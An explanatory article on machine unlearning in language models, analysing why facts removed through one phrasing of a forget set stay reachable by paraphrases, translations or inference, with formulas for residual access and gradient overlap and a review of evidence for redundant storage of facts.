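# Why unlearning a fact on some phrasings leaves it reachable by others: forget sets and redundantly stored knowledge in language models

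## Unlearning, forget sets and the many ways to ask for a fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove the influence of some of its training data while keeping its other abilities. In large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, that data may be a private person's details, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Demand comes partly from privacy law, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats this as ideal but usually impractical, because training a large model costs so much. Most methods therefore train the finished model a little further to remove the data's influence.

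Facts removed in this way tend to come back when someone asks differently. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrasing of the questions could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. One explanation is that a model can reach a fact in several partly separate ways, and unlearning mostly damages the ways exercised by the text used for unlearning. Judging that explanation requires some definitions.

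### Facts and the two sets of text

Researchers often write a fact as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. For example, (Reid Perry, father, Richard Perry) means "Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry". Both men come from a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, which Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Because the people are invented, a model is very unlikely to have read about them before the experiment.

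The forget set is the collection of texts or question-answer pairs that developers use to train a model to lose a piece of knowledge. A forget set for removing Reid Perry's parentage might hold just the question "Who is Reid Perry's father?" and its answer. The retain set is the collection of texts they use during unlearning to keep everything else intact, such as the jobs and birthplaces of the other Perrys. The difficulty starts because a triple is an abstraction, and a forget set can contain only particular sentences that express it.

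Many experiments in this field use *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Experimenters first train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them without forgetting the rest.

### Four unlearning methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the answers in the forget set become less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that it soon makes a model produce gibberish.

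Gradient difference does the same on the forget set while training normally on the retain set, which limits the damage to other knowledge.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed to address the collapse, adapts the training that teaches chatbots to prefer one answer to another, but uses only the rejected answer. Training lowers that answer's probability with a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability and β is a positive constant. The weight starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely.

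Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget texts toward a fixed random vector and keeps its activations on retain texts near their original values. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) points out that if a question about someone's father and a question about the same person's mother both produce that vector, the later layers of the model have to answer them the same way.

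These methods differ, but in all of them the sentences in the forget set are the only indication of what the model should forget.

### Routes to a fact

A route is a way of reaching a fact: a wording, a question format, a pairing of query and answer language, a related entity or a chain of reasoning. Someone who wants to know about Reid's father could ask

- directly: "Who is Reid Perry's father?"
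- in reverse: "Who are Richard Perry's children?"
- as multiple choice: "Is Reid Perry's father (A) Owen Gray, (B) Richard Perry, (C) Xavier Ross or (D) Martin Lee?"
- in another language: "¿Quién es el padre de Reid Perry?"
- through a related person: "Who is the father of Reid's sibling Quentin?"

If the forget set holds only the direct question, that question is a trained route and the other four are untrained. Transfer is how much unlearning on one route also lowers access through another.

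A small change in wording can create a new route to a fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, state the Perry fact once with Reid as the grammatical subject and once with "the father of Reid Perry" as the subject, a change that a human reader would hardly notice. The reversed question, which asks for Richard's child, differs more because Richard has four children in their version of the family, so Reid is only one of four correct answers.

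The model answers the multiple-choice question with a letter instead of a name. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, observe that forget training may lower the probability of the name while nothing in the forget set lowers the probability of the letter beside it. Translation can also change the answer. "Richard Perry" stays the same in Spanish, but in Russian it is written in Cyrillic. For this reason, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) record the query language and the answer language separately in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, whose benchmark covers 174 pairings of language and script.

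The related-person route differs from the others because it may not require any memory of Reid's father. A model that can still name Quentin's father and recall that Quentin and Reid are siblings has enough information to infer who Reid's father is. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, illustrate this with the Harry Potter novels. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

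### Residual access

Comparing routes calls for a common scale. A usual starting point is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes) so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Call this score p. Skow and colleagues take it from three models: the original one, which learned the facts; the unlearned one; and a retain-only reference model, which went through the same training as the original but never saw the forget data. Residual access on a route is then

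R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_original − p_reference)

An R of 1 means unlearning had no effect on that route, and an R of 0 means the unlearned model does no better than one that was never trained on the fact.

Suppose that on the direct question the original model gives "Richard Perry" a score of 0.89, the reference model 0.09 and the unlearned model 0.13. Then R = (0.13 − 0.09) / (0.89 − 0.09) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, so 5 percent of the acquired access remains. If the three scores on the Spanish question are 0.69, 0.09 and 0.39, then R = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and half of the acquired access remains.

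The reference model scores 0.09 without having been trained on any text about the Perrys because children often share their father's surname. A model might give "Perry" a probability of 0.81 and "Richard" only 0.01, and the geometric mean of the two is 0.09. A raw score of zero is therefore the wrong target for unlearning.

The same thing happens on real benchmarks. Maini and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on questions about TOFU's fictional authors before any training on them, and 0.985 afterwards. They used ROUGE, which measures how many words of the correct answer appear in the same order in the model's answer. One correct answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that wrote the same sentence but ended it with "Romance" would match eight of the ten words and still get the fact wrong. On four-option multiple choice,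 guessing scores 25 percent on average, and Shkabrii and colleagues set their forgetting target at that level for such a test. Consistently scoring well below chance would be a bad sign, because a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it reliably.

R can therefore fall below zero, so an average can hide leakage on some routes when unlearning overshoots on others. When Skow and colleagues applied gradient difference in one language and then translated both question and answer into others, the average R was about −0.1, but the worst language still kept 26 percent of its access.

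R is also unreliable when its denominator, the gain from learning the fact, is small. If learning the fact raised the score only from 0.10 to 0.12 in a language the model handles poorly, a score of 0.11 after unlearning gives an R of 0.5, and a score of 0.12 gives an R of 1. A difference of 0.01 in the score changes the result from "half removed" to "nothing removed". With a gain of 0.80, the same difference would change R by little more than 0.01. In their search for the languages that leak worst, Skow and colleagues exclude routes on which the original model scored below 0.10 or beat the reference by less than 0.05. Even at that cut-off, an error of 0.01 shifts R by 0.2, so a high residual on a barely learned route is somewhat suspect.

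The reference model has two further limits. First, it exists only when experimenters taught the facts as part of the experiment. Models learn facts about famous people in their original training, and there is normally no matching copy trained without those facts, so researchers tend to report the raw fall in probability instead. Second, if the retain set includes Quentin's father and the sibling relation, the reference model may be able to infer Reid's father. Its score on the related-person route will then be high, and R will be near zero even though the answer can still be retrieved.

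### The argument in three steps

The explanation for leakage can now take the form of an argument:

1. A model can reach a fact by partly separate routes.
2. Forget training changes mainly the routes that its own text uses.
3. Untrained routes therefore leak, and a forget set that covers more routes should leak less.

The claim that a fact can be reached by separate routes requires only that some of the processing behind one route plays no part in another, such as the step that parses a Spanish question or the step that turns a name into the letter B. The model could hold one shared representation of the fact or several copies. It would count against the claim if training or damage aimed at any one route always changed every other route by the same proportion.

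Forget training should mostly affect the routes it trains on, because each method computes its changes from the forget-set sentences. Another route shifts only as far as it depends on the same weights in a similar way. The retain set may even preserve some routes. If it contains the question about Quentin's father, gradient difference trains the model to keep half of the related-person route. Maini and colleagues worried early on that unlearning might change a model's output only for queries close to a particular one.

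Ye and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in a test on facts about 200 well-known people. They used question-answer pairs to train a model to reply with refusals such as "I don't know". The probability of the correct answer fell by 58 percent on plain questions, 34 percent on fill-in-the-blank items and 5 percent on multiple choice. These are raw falls, not measured against a reference model, and they somewhat understate forgetting on multiple choice. A model that started out nearly certain and ended up guessing among four options would show a drop of only about 75 percent, though 5 percent is still very little by comparison.

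If a model trained on a narrow forget set still worked but had low and equal residual access on every untrained route, that would count against this second claim. The model must still work because one that produces gibberish after gradient ascent fails on every route at once, which looks like perfect transfer. Skow and colleagues guard against this by stopping each run at the first checkpoint where removal in the trained languages averages at least 95 percent, with no trained language below 90 percent.

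The first two claims imply that an untrained route will still leak the fact after unlearning if the original model could answer through that route. If unlearning regularly closed such routes as far as the trained ones, this conclusion would be false, and so would at least one of the two claims.

The prediction that a broader forget set closes more of the untrained routes to a fact is riskier. A forget set's breadth is the number of different routes to each fact that it contains, not the amount of text, so ten copies of one question are no broader than one copy. A fair test would vary only the breadth, holding fixed the amount of text and the degree of forgetting on the trained routes. The prediction would fail if ten rewordings left the remaining routes as open as ten repetitions of one wording did. A success would be harder to interpret, because training on each added route might have disabled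 something specific to that route, or the variety might have pushed the training toward something that all the routes share.

Wu and colleagues made a related prediction, that a fact taught in several wordings should be harder to erase because the unlearning algorithm has to suppress every one. They trained models on either one or three descriptions of each fact, then measured how much other knowledge survived as the target facts faded. As predicted, unlearning was harder when only the facts to be forgotten had three descriptions. But it went better when every fact had three, including the ones to be kept, than when every fact had one. The number of wordings to suppress cannot explain this second result by itself. Part of the reason may be that facts taught in several wordings are also harder to damage by accident, since unlearning was also easier when only the retained facts had three descriptions.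 Wu and colleagues ran the comparison with the idea that varied wording makes a model organise what it learns more systematically, which would give forget training a clearer target.

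## Two accounts of storage: one shared representation or several copies

Wu and colleagues tested two expectations based on different accounts of how a model's weights store a fact. The weights could hold a separate copy for each wording of the fact, or one shared representation that all the wordings lead to.

On the shared-representation account, a model stores a fact once and uses that same representation however the question is phrased. "Who is Reid Perry's father?" and "¿Quién es el padre de Reid Perry?" go through different early processing, but the same weights then supply the answer, and later layers put it into the required form, such as a name or a letter. If the Spanish question still works after unlearning in English, then on this account the stored fact has survived, and forget training has only disrupted how the model gets from the English question to the fact or from the fact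 to the English answer.

On the route-specific-copy account, different routes to a fact use different stored copies of it. Unlearning in English may have completely destroyed the English copy. The Spanish question still retrieves the fact because training on the forget set did not change the Spanish copy.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, come closest to a formal definition of copies. They call a model compartmentalized when it treats c presentations of the same content as partly or completely distinct, so that it may need as many as c representations. To create an extreme case, they gave every word several unrelated token numbers, so that small models read English text in up to eight vocabularies with nothing visibly in common. With more vocabularies, the models learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. The penalty disappeared when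 matching words began training with identical internal values. A shared solution therefore existed but ordinary training had not found it, which suggests that a model may store copies even when they are wasteful.

There is also a mixed view, in which some routes share a representation and others do not, or a single answer draws on both shared and route-specific weights. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this in models of about 2 million parameters, trained on invented birth and death facts in two artificial languages. Some models represented the same fact similarly in both languages and others kept the languages separate, and models could recall a fact learned in one language when asked in the other only where the representations had merged. One model recalled both years and cities perfectly within a language, but across languages it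 was perfect only on years and failed on many cities. Separation was more likely when the language of a sentence helped the model guess the answer (for example, Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities) and when the languages were easy to tell apart. The artificial languages were sets of sentence templates with names spelled the same in both, so the result shows that a network can mix the two arrangements, but not how often large models do.

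### Three things called redundancy

A fact can be redundant in a model because the model stores several copies of it, because several paths lead to a single stored representation, or because the model can derive it from other facts. Only the first case fits the several-copies account, and only if each copy is reached by its own path. The three cases need different remedies.

Suppose two groups of weights each link Reid to Richard. This duplication causes leakage only if different questions rely on different groups. If every question relies on both, unlearning the answer to the English question weakens both, and the Spanish answer fades too. Degenerate knowledge neurons, sets of neurons any one of which suffices for a fact, are therefore evidence that a model stores copies, but not that different questions use different copies.

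If the fact has several entry paths, the model stores a single link from Reid to Richard, and English and Spanish use separate mechanisms to retrieve it. Damaging the English mechanism leaves the link and the Spanish mechanism intact.

A model can derive the link between Reid and Richard through Reid's sibling Quentin without storing that link. Neither storage account addresses this case, because removing every copy of the fact would still leave the model able to derive it. Wang and colleagues treat this as a graph problem and look for a minimum cut, the smallest set of supporting facts whose removal breaks every chain leading to the target.

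### Gradient overlap

Whether unlearning on one route affects another depends on how much the two routes' gradients have in common. Let s₁ be the log-probability of the correct answer on route 1, and let g₁ be its gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast s₁ rises as each weight increases. Gradient ascent on the loss takes a small step of size η that lowers s₁:

Δw = −η g₁

For a small step, the change in any score is roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights, multiplied weight by weight and added up. For the trained route and for another route, 2, this gives

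Δs₁ ≈ −η (g₁ · g₁)

Δs₂ ≈ −η (g₂ · g₁)

The second change divided by the first is r = (g₂ · g₁) / (g₁ · g₁), the gradient overlap. If the two gradients are equally long, r is the cosine of the angle between them. At r = 1/2, the Spanish score falls half as much as the English score, and at r = 0, a small step in English leaves the Spanish score unchanged.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, apply the same approximation to unlearning. They took 20 of TOFU's invented authors, used gradient ascent on five questions about each, and left out five others that the model had also learned. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.31 on the questions in the forget set and to 0.62 on the omitted ones. But it had also fallen to 0.66 on questions about different authors, so nearly all of the drop on the omitted questions was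 general damage. The omitted questions fell little further than those about different authors because the forget set's gradients overlapped about as little with the gradients of either group. The result illustrates the approximation, but it doesn't test leakage between routes to a single fact, because the omitted questions asked for other facts.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. It compared gradient overlap with how far an edit spread to related questions, and found a correlation that reached 0.85. Between Chinese and English versions of a fact, the overlap was close to zero and edits hardly carried over. However, sentences that contradict each other can also have high overlap. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed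 "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the plain and negated sentences were very similar.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, is less favourable to gradient similarity. It measured the side effects of edits on other, often unrelated facts, using three models and five editing methods. Gradient similarity had rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the side effects, compared with 0.70 to 0.92 for similarity between activations at a single middle layer. This may be partly because such editing methods change only a few middle layers, whereas the gradient measure covers the whole model. Whatever the reason, overlap calculated over all the weights is a rough guide to what a particular method will do.

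### A linear illustration

A simple linear model shows what overlap implies for forget-set breadth. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any language model.

Let the score on each route be a weighted sum of fixed features, so that its gradient never changes. Count scores from the level of the retain-only reference model, and let every route start at 1. All gradients have length 1, and any two have overlap r. Now train k routes until each scores 0. Gradient training can change the weights only along the gradients of the routes it uses, and since the routes are symmetrical, it uses each to the same extent, a:

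Δw = −a (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

Each trained route falls by a from its own gradient and by ar from each of the other k − 1. The total has to be 1, so a = 1 / (1 + (k − 1)r). An untrained route falls by ar from each of the k trained routes, or kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) altogether. The fraction that it keeps is therefore

(1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Scores start from the reference level, so this fraction is the route's residual access. With r = 1/2, residual access is 1/2 after training on one route, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three.

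| Overlap r | 1 route trained | 2 routes | 3 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 75% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row corresponds to pure copies. An untrained route there retains full recall no matter how many other routes the forget set contains, so the only way to remove the fact from that route is to train on it. In the bottom row, the routes share everything, so training on one is enough. Adding more routes to the forget set reduces recall through untrained routes only between these extremes, and when overlap is low, it takes many routes to make much difference.

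Training on more routes lowers the scores of untrained routes further. Each route's gradient has a part common to all routes, which accounts for a share r of the gradient's squared length, and a private part that no other route uses. At r = 1/2, training on a single route produces half of that route's fall through the common weights and half through the private ones. With three routes, all three push the common weights in the same direction, while each private push lowers only its own route's score, so the common weights produce three quarters of each trained route's fall. An untrained route falls only through the common weights, so it keeps a quarter of its score instead of the half it keeps after single-route training.

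Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* for networks that learn one task after another. When features stay fixed, the damage to an old task depends on the angles between that task's features and those of the new tasks.

However, the forget texts may have something other than the fact in common. Many of TOFU's questions ask "What is the full name of the author born in…", and the answers repeat the phrase before giving a name. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that unlearning on such questions suppressed the stock phrase more than the names. When they reworded the questions in varied ways, unlearning suppressed the phrase and the names more evenly. In this case, broadening the forget set made its wording less uniform, which shifted the update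 toward the names to be forgotten.

### What low overlap leaves open

Two routes can use the same stored copy of a fact and still have a low overlap, so r does not necessarily measure shared storage. Qin and colleagues interpret it as such a measure when they use gradients to represent where a model keeps a fact.

The reason lies in how a gradient arises. For one token at one layer, *Backward Lens* (2024) describes the gradient as the product of the activations coming into the layer, x, and the error signal coming back from the output, δ. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, spell out the consequence for a model's output layer, and the same algebra applies to any weight matrix:

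overlap of gradients (before scaling for length) = (δ₁ · δ₂) × (x₁ · x₂)

The overlap is near zero if either factor is. English and Spanish words produce different activations in the early layers, so gradients there may barely overlap even if both questions later reach the same store. A multiple-choice question can lower the other factor, because the error signal for the letter "B" differs from the one for "Richard". Suppose half of each gradient's squared length lies in weights for reading the question, which the two routes don't share, and the other half lies in a store they share completely. Then r = 1/2, even though there is only one store.

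*EngramEdit* (2026) shows how an edit's effect can depend on the wording of a question. It edits a model that looks up part of its memory by short word sequences, so a reworded question benefits from an edit if it contains a sequence whose entry the edit changed. Of 4,000 new paraphrases, 1.95 percent activated no updated entry for their own fact, but these accounted for about half of all failures.

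The illustration shows that the two accounts can produce identical leakage. Let r = 1/2, and suppose training reduces route 1's score to 0. If the common weights originally supplied the whole score of 1 on every route, training cuts their contribution to 1/2 and pushes the contribution of route 1's private weights down to −1/2. Route 2 then scores 1/2, because the shared store is half intact and is blocked only on route 1. If common and private weights instead originally supplied 1/2 each, the same training brings both contributions to 0 on route 1, while route 2 keeps the 1/2 from its own private weights, an untouched partial copy. Residual access on route 2 is 50 percent in both cases.

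This ambiguity makes some apparently conflicting findings compatible. Qin and colleagues' near-zero overlap between Chinese and English looks like evidence for separate copies. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) supports a shared representation instead. It traces facts to similar layers regardless of language, and reports that a blend of the internal states for "capital of Canada" in English and Dutch can still yield the right answer. A model with one store and separate entry paths could produce both results, but they don't settle the question, since two copies could also sit in the same layers. Qin and colleagues also found that three wordings of a fact produced gradients of similar size at each layer, and suggested that specific parameters may encode it. That check has a similar weakness, because gradients of equal size can still point in different directions.

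Language models are also not linear. Their gradients change as training moves the weights, and the error in the one-step formula grows with the square of the step size, as the fuller version in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) shows. For ordinary fine-tuning, the linear picture may hold up fairly well. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table of the gradient overlaps between examples, and found that it changed in size during training but kept almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that fine-tuning stays close to linear without measuring it, and keeps it close by penalising movement away from the original model. Gradient ascent has no such penalty, so Kim and colleagues use their formula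 only to predict the direction and relative order of effects one step at a time. The fractions in the table are also best read as a guide to direction and order. More overlap and more breadth should mean less leakage, but the fraction after two routes need not be exactly 1/3.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Since leakage alone fits both accounts, a useful test has to find something on which they disagree. Four candidates follow from the definitions.

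One test is to switch off parts of the original model, singly and together (ablation). If all routes read one store, disabling it should end every route at once without damaging the model's comprehension of the questions. If each route has its own copy, disabling one copy should end only its route, and only a joint ablation should end them all. In the r = 1/2 example, removing the common weights before any unlearning would take every route to 0 in the first version and to 1/2 in the second. However, a single store spread over many neurons can also survive the loss of any one of them, and later components sometimes compensate for a missing part. A route that survives a single ablation is therefore weak evidence for a separate copy. Finding that different ablations disable different routes would be stronger evidence.

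Separate copies also take up capacity. If a model keeps one copy of each fact for each of two formats, then at full capacity it should hold about half as many facts in both formats as it could in one. With a shared store, adding a second format should take up roughly the same capacity however many facts there are, because the model has to learn how to read the format only once. This test works only near the limit, since a model with spare capacity could keep duplicates without any visible loss. For this reason, Howe and Wingate trained small models for very long periods.

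Transfer to untrained routes is the easiest prediction to check but the least decisive. If a fact is stored purely as separate copies, residual access on an untrained route should stay near 1 however broad the forget set is, provided that the model has suffered no general damage. If broader training regularly lowers access on routes it never used, that rules out pure copies. It doesn't distinguish the mixed view from a single store with separate entry paths, because both allow intermediate overlap. Testing many routes at once helps a little. Skow and colleagues use 24 kinds of rewording, with an unchanged question as a control, so they can check whether leakage comes in clusters, as it would if some groups of routes shared a copy and others did not.

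The remaining test starts from a model that has unlearned a fact on several routes and tries to bring it back with one intervention, such as restoring the original weights in one layer or cancelling a single pattern of activation. If forget training suppressed the output of a common store, one well-chosen repair should revive many routes together, whereas separately damaged copies should each need their own repair. The intervention must not supply the answer, because retraining on "Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry" would teach the fact again, and that learning could spread to other routes through gradient overlap. Yoon and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning unlearned models on similarly worded questions about other authors. The forgotten names came back, so they must still have been in the weights. But they came back on the kind of question used in the forget set, so it is unclear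 whether other routes would also have recovered.

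## Evidence that a fact can be stored in more than one place

Ablation experiments on single neurons gave researchers their first direct evidence that language models store extra copies of facts. The experiments build on *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), in which Dai and colleagues proposed that a handful of neurons store each fact. The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between word positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and contains these neurons.

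### Neurons that can replace one another

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, begin by locating a fact's neurons with a method called integrated gradients. They give the model a question such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___". Let F(w) be the probability of the right answer when one neuron has the value w. The neuron's actual value is w̄, and w′ is a baseline, which they obtain by blanking out part of the question. The neuron's score is

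(w̄ − w′) × ∫₀¹ F′(w′ + α(w̄ − w′)) dα

In practice, the method raises the neuron's activation from w′ to w̄ in small steps and averages the slope of F across those steps. The slope at a single point would be misleading, because a neuron that is already fully on can have a slope near zero even when the answer depends on it. Neurons that score above a threshold count as the fact's knowledge neurons.

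As written, the formula changes one neuron's value while holding the others fixed, so the score equals F(w̄) − F(w′), the probability that this neuron adds. If other neurons can fully replace it, it adds almost nothing, so the method could miss the neurons whose role is most completely duplicated.

A set D of knowledge neurons is degenerate if it meets two conditions. Write P for the answer's normal probability and P(−S) for its probability after suppressing the neurons in S. Then

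P − P(−S) ≤ T_low for every S that contains some but not all of D

P − P(−D) > T_high

where T_low and T_high are thresholds for a small and a large loss. Any one surviving neuron is enough for the answer, and losing them all destroys it.

Ten knowledge neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets but only 45 pairs, so the search tests only pairs. It first discards every neuron that matters when suppressed alone, then suppresses the remaining ones two at a time. It would miss a fact held by three interchangeable neurons, because suppressing any two leaves the third.

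Pairs of this kind appeared in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and also in ordinary BERT and GPT-2, so they are not simply the result of multilingual models keeping one neuron per language. The paper reports where in the network the pairs are, but not how much suppressing them lowered the answer's probability. Its practical evidence is a fact-checking test in which strong activation of the neurons marks a statement as true. For GPT-2 in English, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.021 to 0.415. But the neurons came from other facts with the same relation. They may respond to correct capitals in general, which would make them unlikely to be duplicate stores of one particular capital.

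The follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), drops the restriction to pairs. It groups knowledge neurons into clusters by how strongly they connect, keeps the clusters that can each support the answer alone, and suppresses them in every combination. In GPT-2, suppressing some of the clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.32 percent on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60 percent. For the neurons that the 2023 method picked out, partial suppression raised the probability by 0.8 percent and full suppression lowered it by only 0.9 percent, so they failed the second condition.

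Partial suppression caused only a small loss partly because each cluster was selected for being able to support the answer on its own. The large loss under full suppression is more informative, but the answer still kept 44 percent of its probability, either because other neurons also hold the fact or because later components compensated. The redundancy is also within a single question, so it does not necessarily make the fact leak through other questions.

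### Different wordings, different neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located neurons separately for several wordings of each fact, then measured overlap as the share of all the neurons found that appeared for more than one wording. In Llama-3-8B, three locating methods agreed in placing 77 percent of facts in a low-overlap group, where overlap averaged 3 percent. This group made up 55 percent of facts in Llama-2-7B and 42 percent in GPT-2. The researchers chose the threshold for the group, and overlap was also modest among Llama-3-8B's remaining facts, averaging 16 to 19 percent.

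They then erased facts by setting the weights of one wording's neurons to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, erasure of low-overlap facts in Llama-3-8B scored 0.34 on the targeted wording and 0.04 on the others. For the remaining facts, it scored 0.28 on the targeted wording and 0.30 on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the low-overlap facts' score on the other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

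This is close to what we would expect if the model stored a separate copy of the fact for each route to it, and it resembles the problem with narrow forget sets. But we would see the same pattern if the model stored the fact once and reached it by a different path for each wording.

The 2023 paper found some sharing of knowledge neurons between English and Chinese. It calls neurons language-independent if they score highly for a fact in both languages, and these sit mostly in the last one or two layers. To test them, the researchers suppressed the neurons and divided the change in the target fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's. They did the same after amplifying the neurons and added the two ratios, so a total of 2 means that the target moved no more than the unrelated fact. Editing one language's neurons and testing the other language gave totals of only 2.1 to 2.4. Editing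 the shared neurons gave 7.2 and 8.9 on the Chinese data in the two multilingual models, but 2.4 and 2.5 on the English data, where editing the two languages' neurons one after the other worked better (3.8 and 4.3). These results fit a mix of shared and language-specific storage better than either alone.

### Doubts about knowledge neurons

All of these results depend on the scoring method finding where a fact is stored. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call this idea "at best, an oversimplification". They used the same method to trace the choice between "this" and "these", a matter of grammar rather than fact, to one neuron for singular and one for plural. Suppressing those neurons shifted probabilities but changed the model's choice in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, they cite tests in which editing the knowledge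 neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases. They conclude that the neurons store patterns of word use and that the rest of the network determines the model's final choice.

*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) objects that earlier work located each fact's neurons from a single question, which may be inaccurate because models answer some phrasings much better than others. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more damaging result. It applied Dai and colleagues' scoring to 20 prompts about different facts, at one layer of a model, and found eight neurons that ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper interprets such neurons as control points that steer the output without storing anything.

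Twenty prompts is a small sample, and the studies used different models. Still, a score that picks out the same neurons for different facts, and different neurons for the same fact, may be measuring something other than facts. The 2023 and 2024 papers on degenerate neurons are best read as evidence that models have interchangeable parts, but what those parts contain is still in doubt.

The closest evidence from newer models is about whole layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 prompts in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name. The layers in between received activations from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the omitted layers were unnecessary.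 They repeated this until they could not remove any more layers.

The shortest working sets had about six steps in Llama, ending around layer 5 on average, and about eight in Qwen, ending around layer 8. When the search could continue into deeper layers, it found a different working set for 80.1 percent of facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. Actual redundancy may be higher, because the search tried only a fraction of possible combinations.

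This is better evidence of redundancy than the neuron scores, because the test depends on whether the model gives the right answer. The result makes it plausible that an 8-billion-parameter model can retrieve a fact at two depths, but Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model uses the deeper layers this way when nobody intervenes. Two working sets may also share some layers, and both work for the same prompt.

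### Why a model may need a fact at two depths

Some questions may force a model to use a deeper copy of a fact. "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" is a latent two-hop question if the model must answer without writing out any reasoning. It has to find Bob's mother, the bridge entity, and then her boss.

A transformer runs through its layers once, from bottom to top, to produce each token. Suppose it stores people's bosses in layer 3 and works out who Bob's mother is by layer 5. It can't go back to layer 3 to look up her boss, so it needs a second copy of that fact in layer 6 or above. If the model first writes "Bob's mother is Ann", it no longer needs the second copy, because it can process Ann's name from the bottom layer up and use the copy in layer 3.

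Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested whether a model must store every fact twice to answer two-hop questions. They measured how much information small models can store. Earlier work had found that well-trained transformers store up to about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. If every fact must be stored twice, only about half as many facts should fit.

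The researchers trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented populations of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 randomly assigned relations to other people, such as "boss", and four other properties, such as birth city. For 10,000 people, naming one person takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so 17 relations take 226 bits per person. Leaving out names and other properties, the three possible ways of answering would require:

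| How the model answers | Bits per person | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One store, used for both hops | 226 | 1.1 million |
| Two stores at different depths | 452 | 2.3 million |
| Every two-hop answer memorised separately | 3,841 | 19 million |

For models answering without written reasoning, the assumption of two stores fitted the 2-bit limit far better than the alternatives. With written reasoning, the models held more than two stores would allow, and their capacity approached the amount expected from a single store.

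The storage limit is uncertain, however. Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits per parameter in their main runs on single-fact questions, and reached 2 only in earlier runs with different settings. If the limit is 1.6, models that appear to hold two full copies at 2 bits per parameter would have room for only about 1.6 copies. The measurements favour substantial duplication, but they are too rough to rule out some sharing between the two depths.

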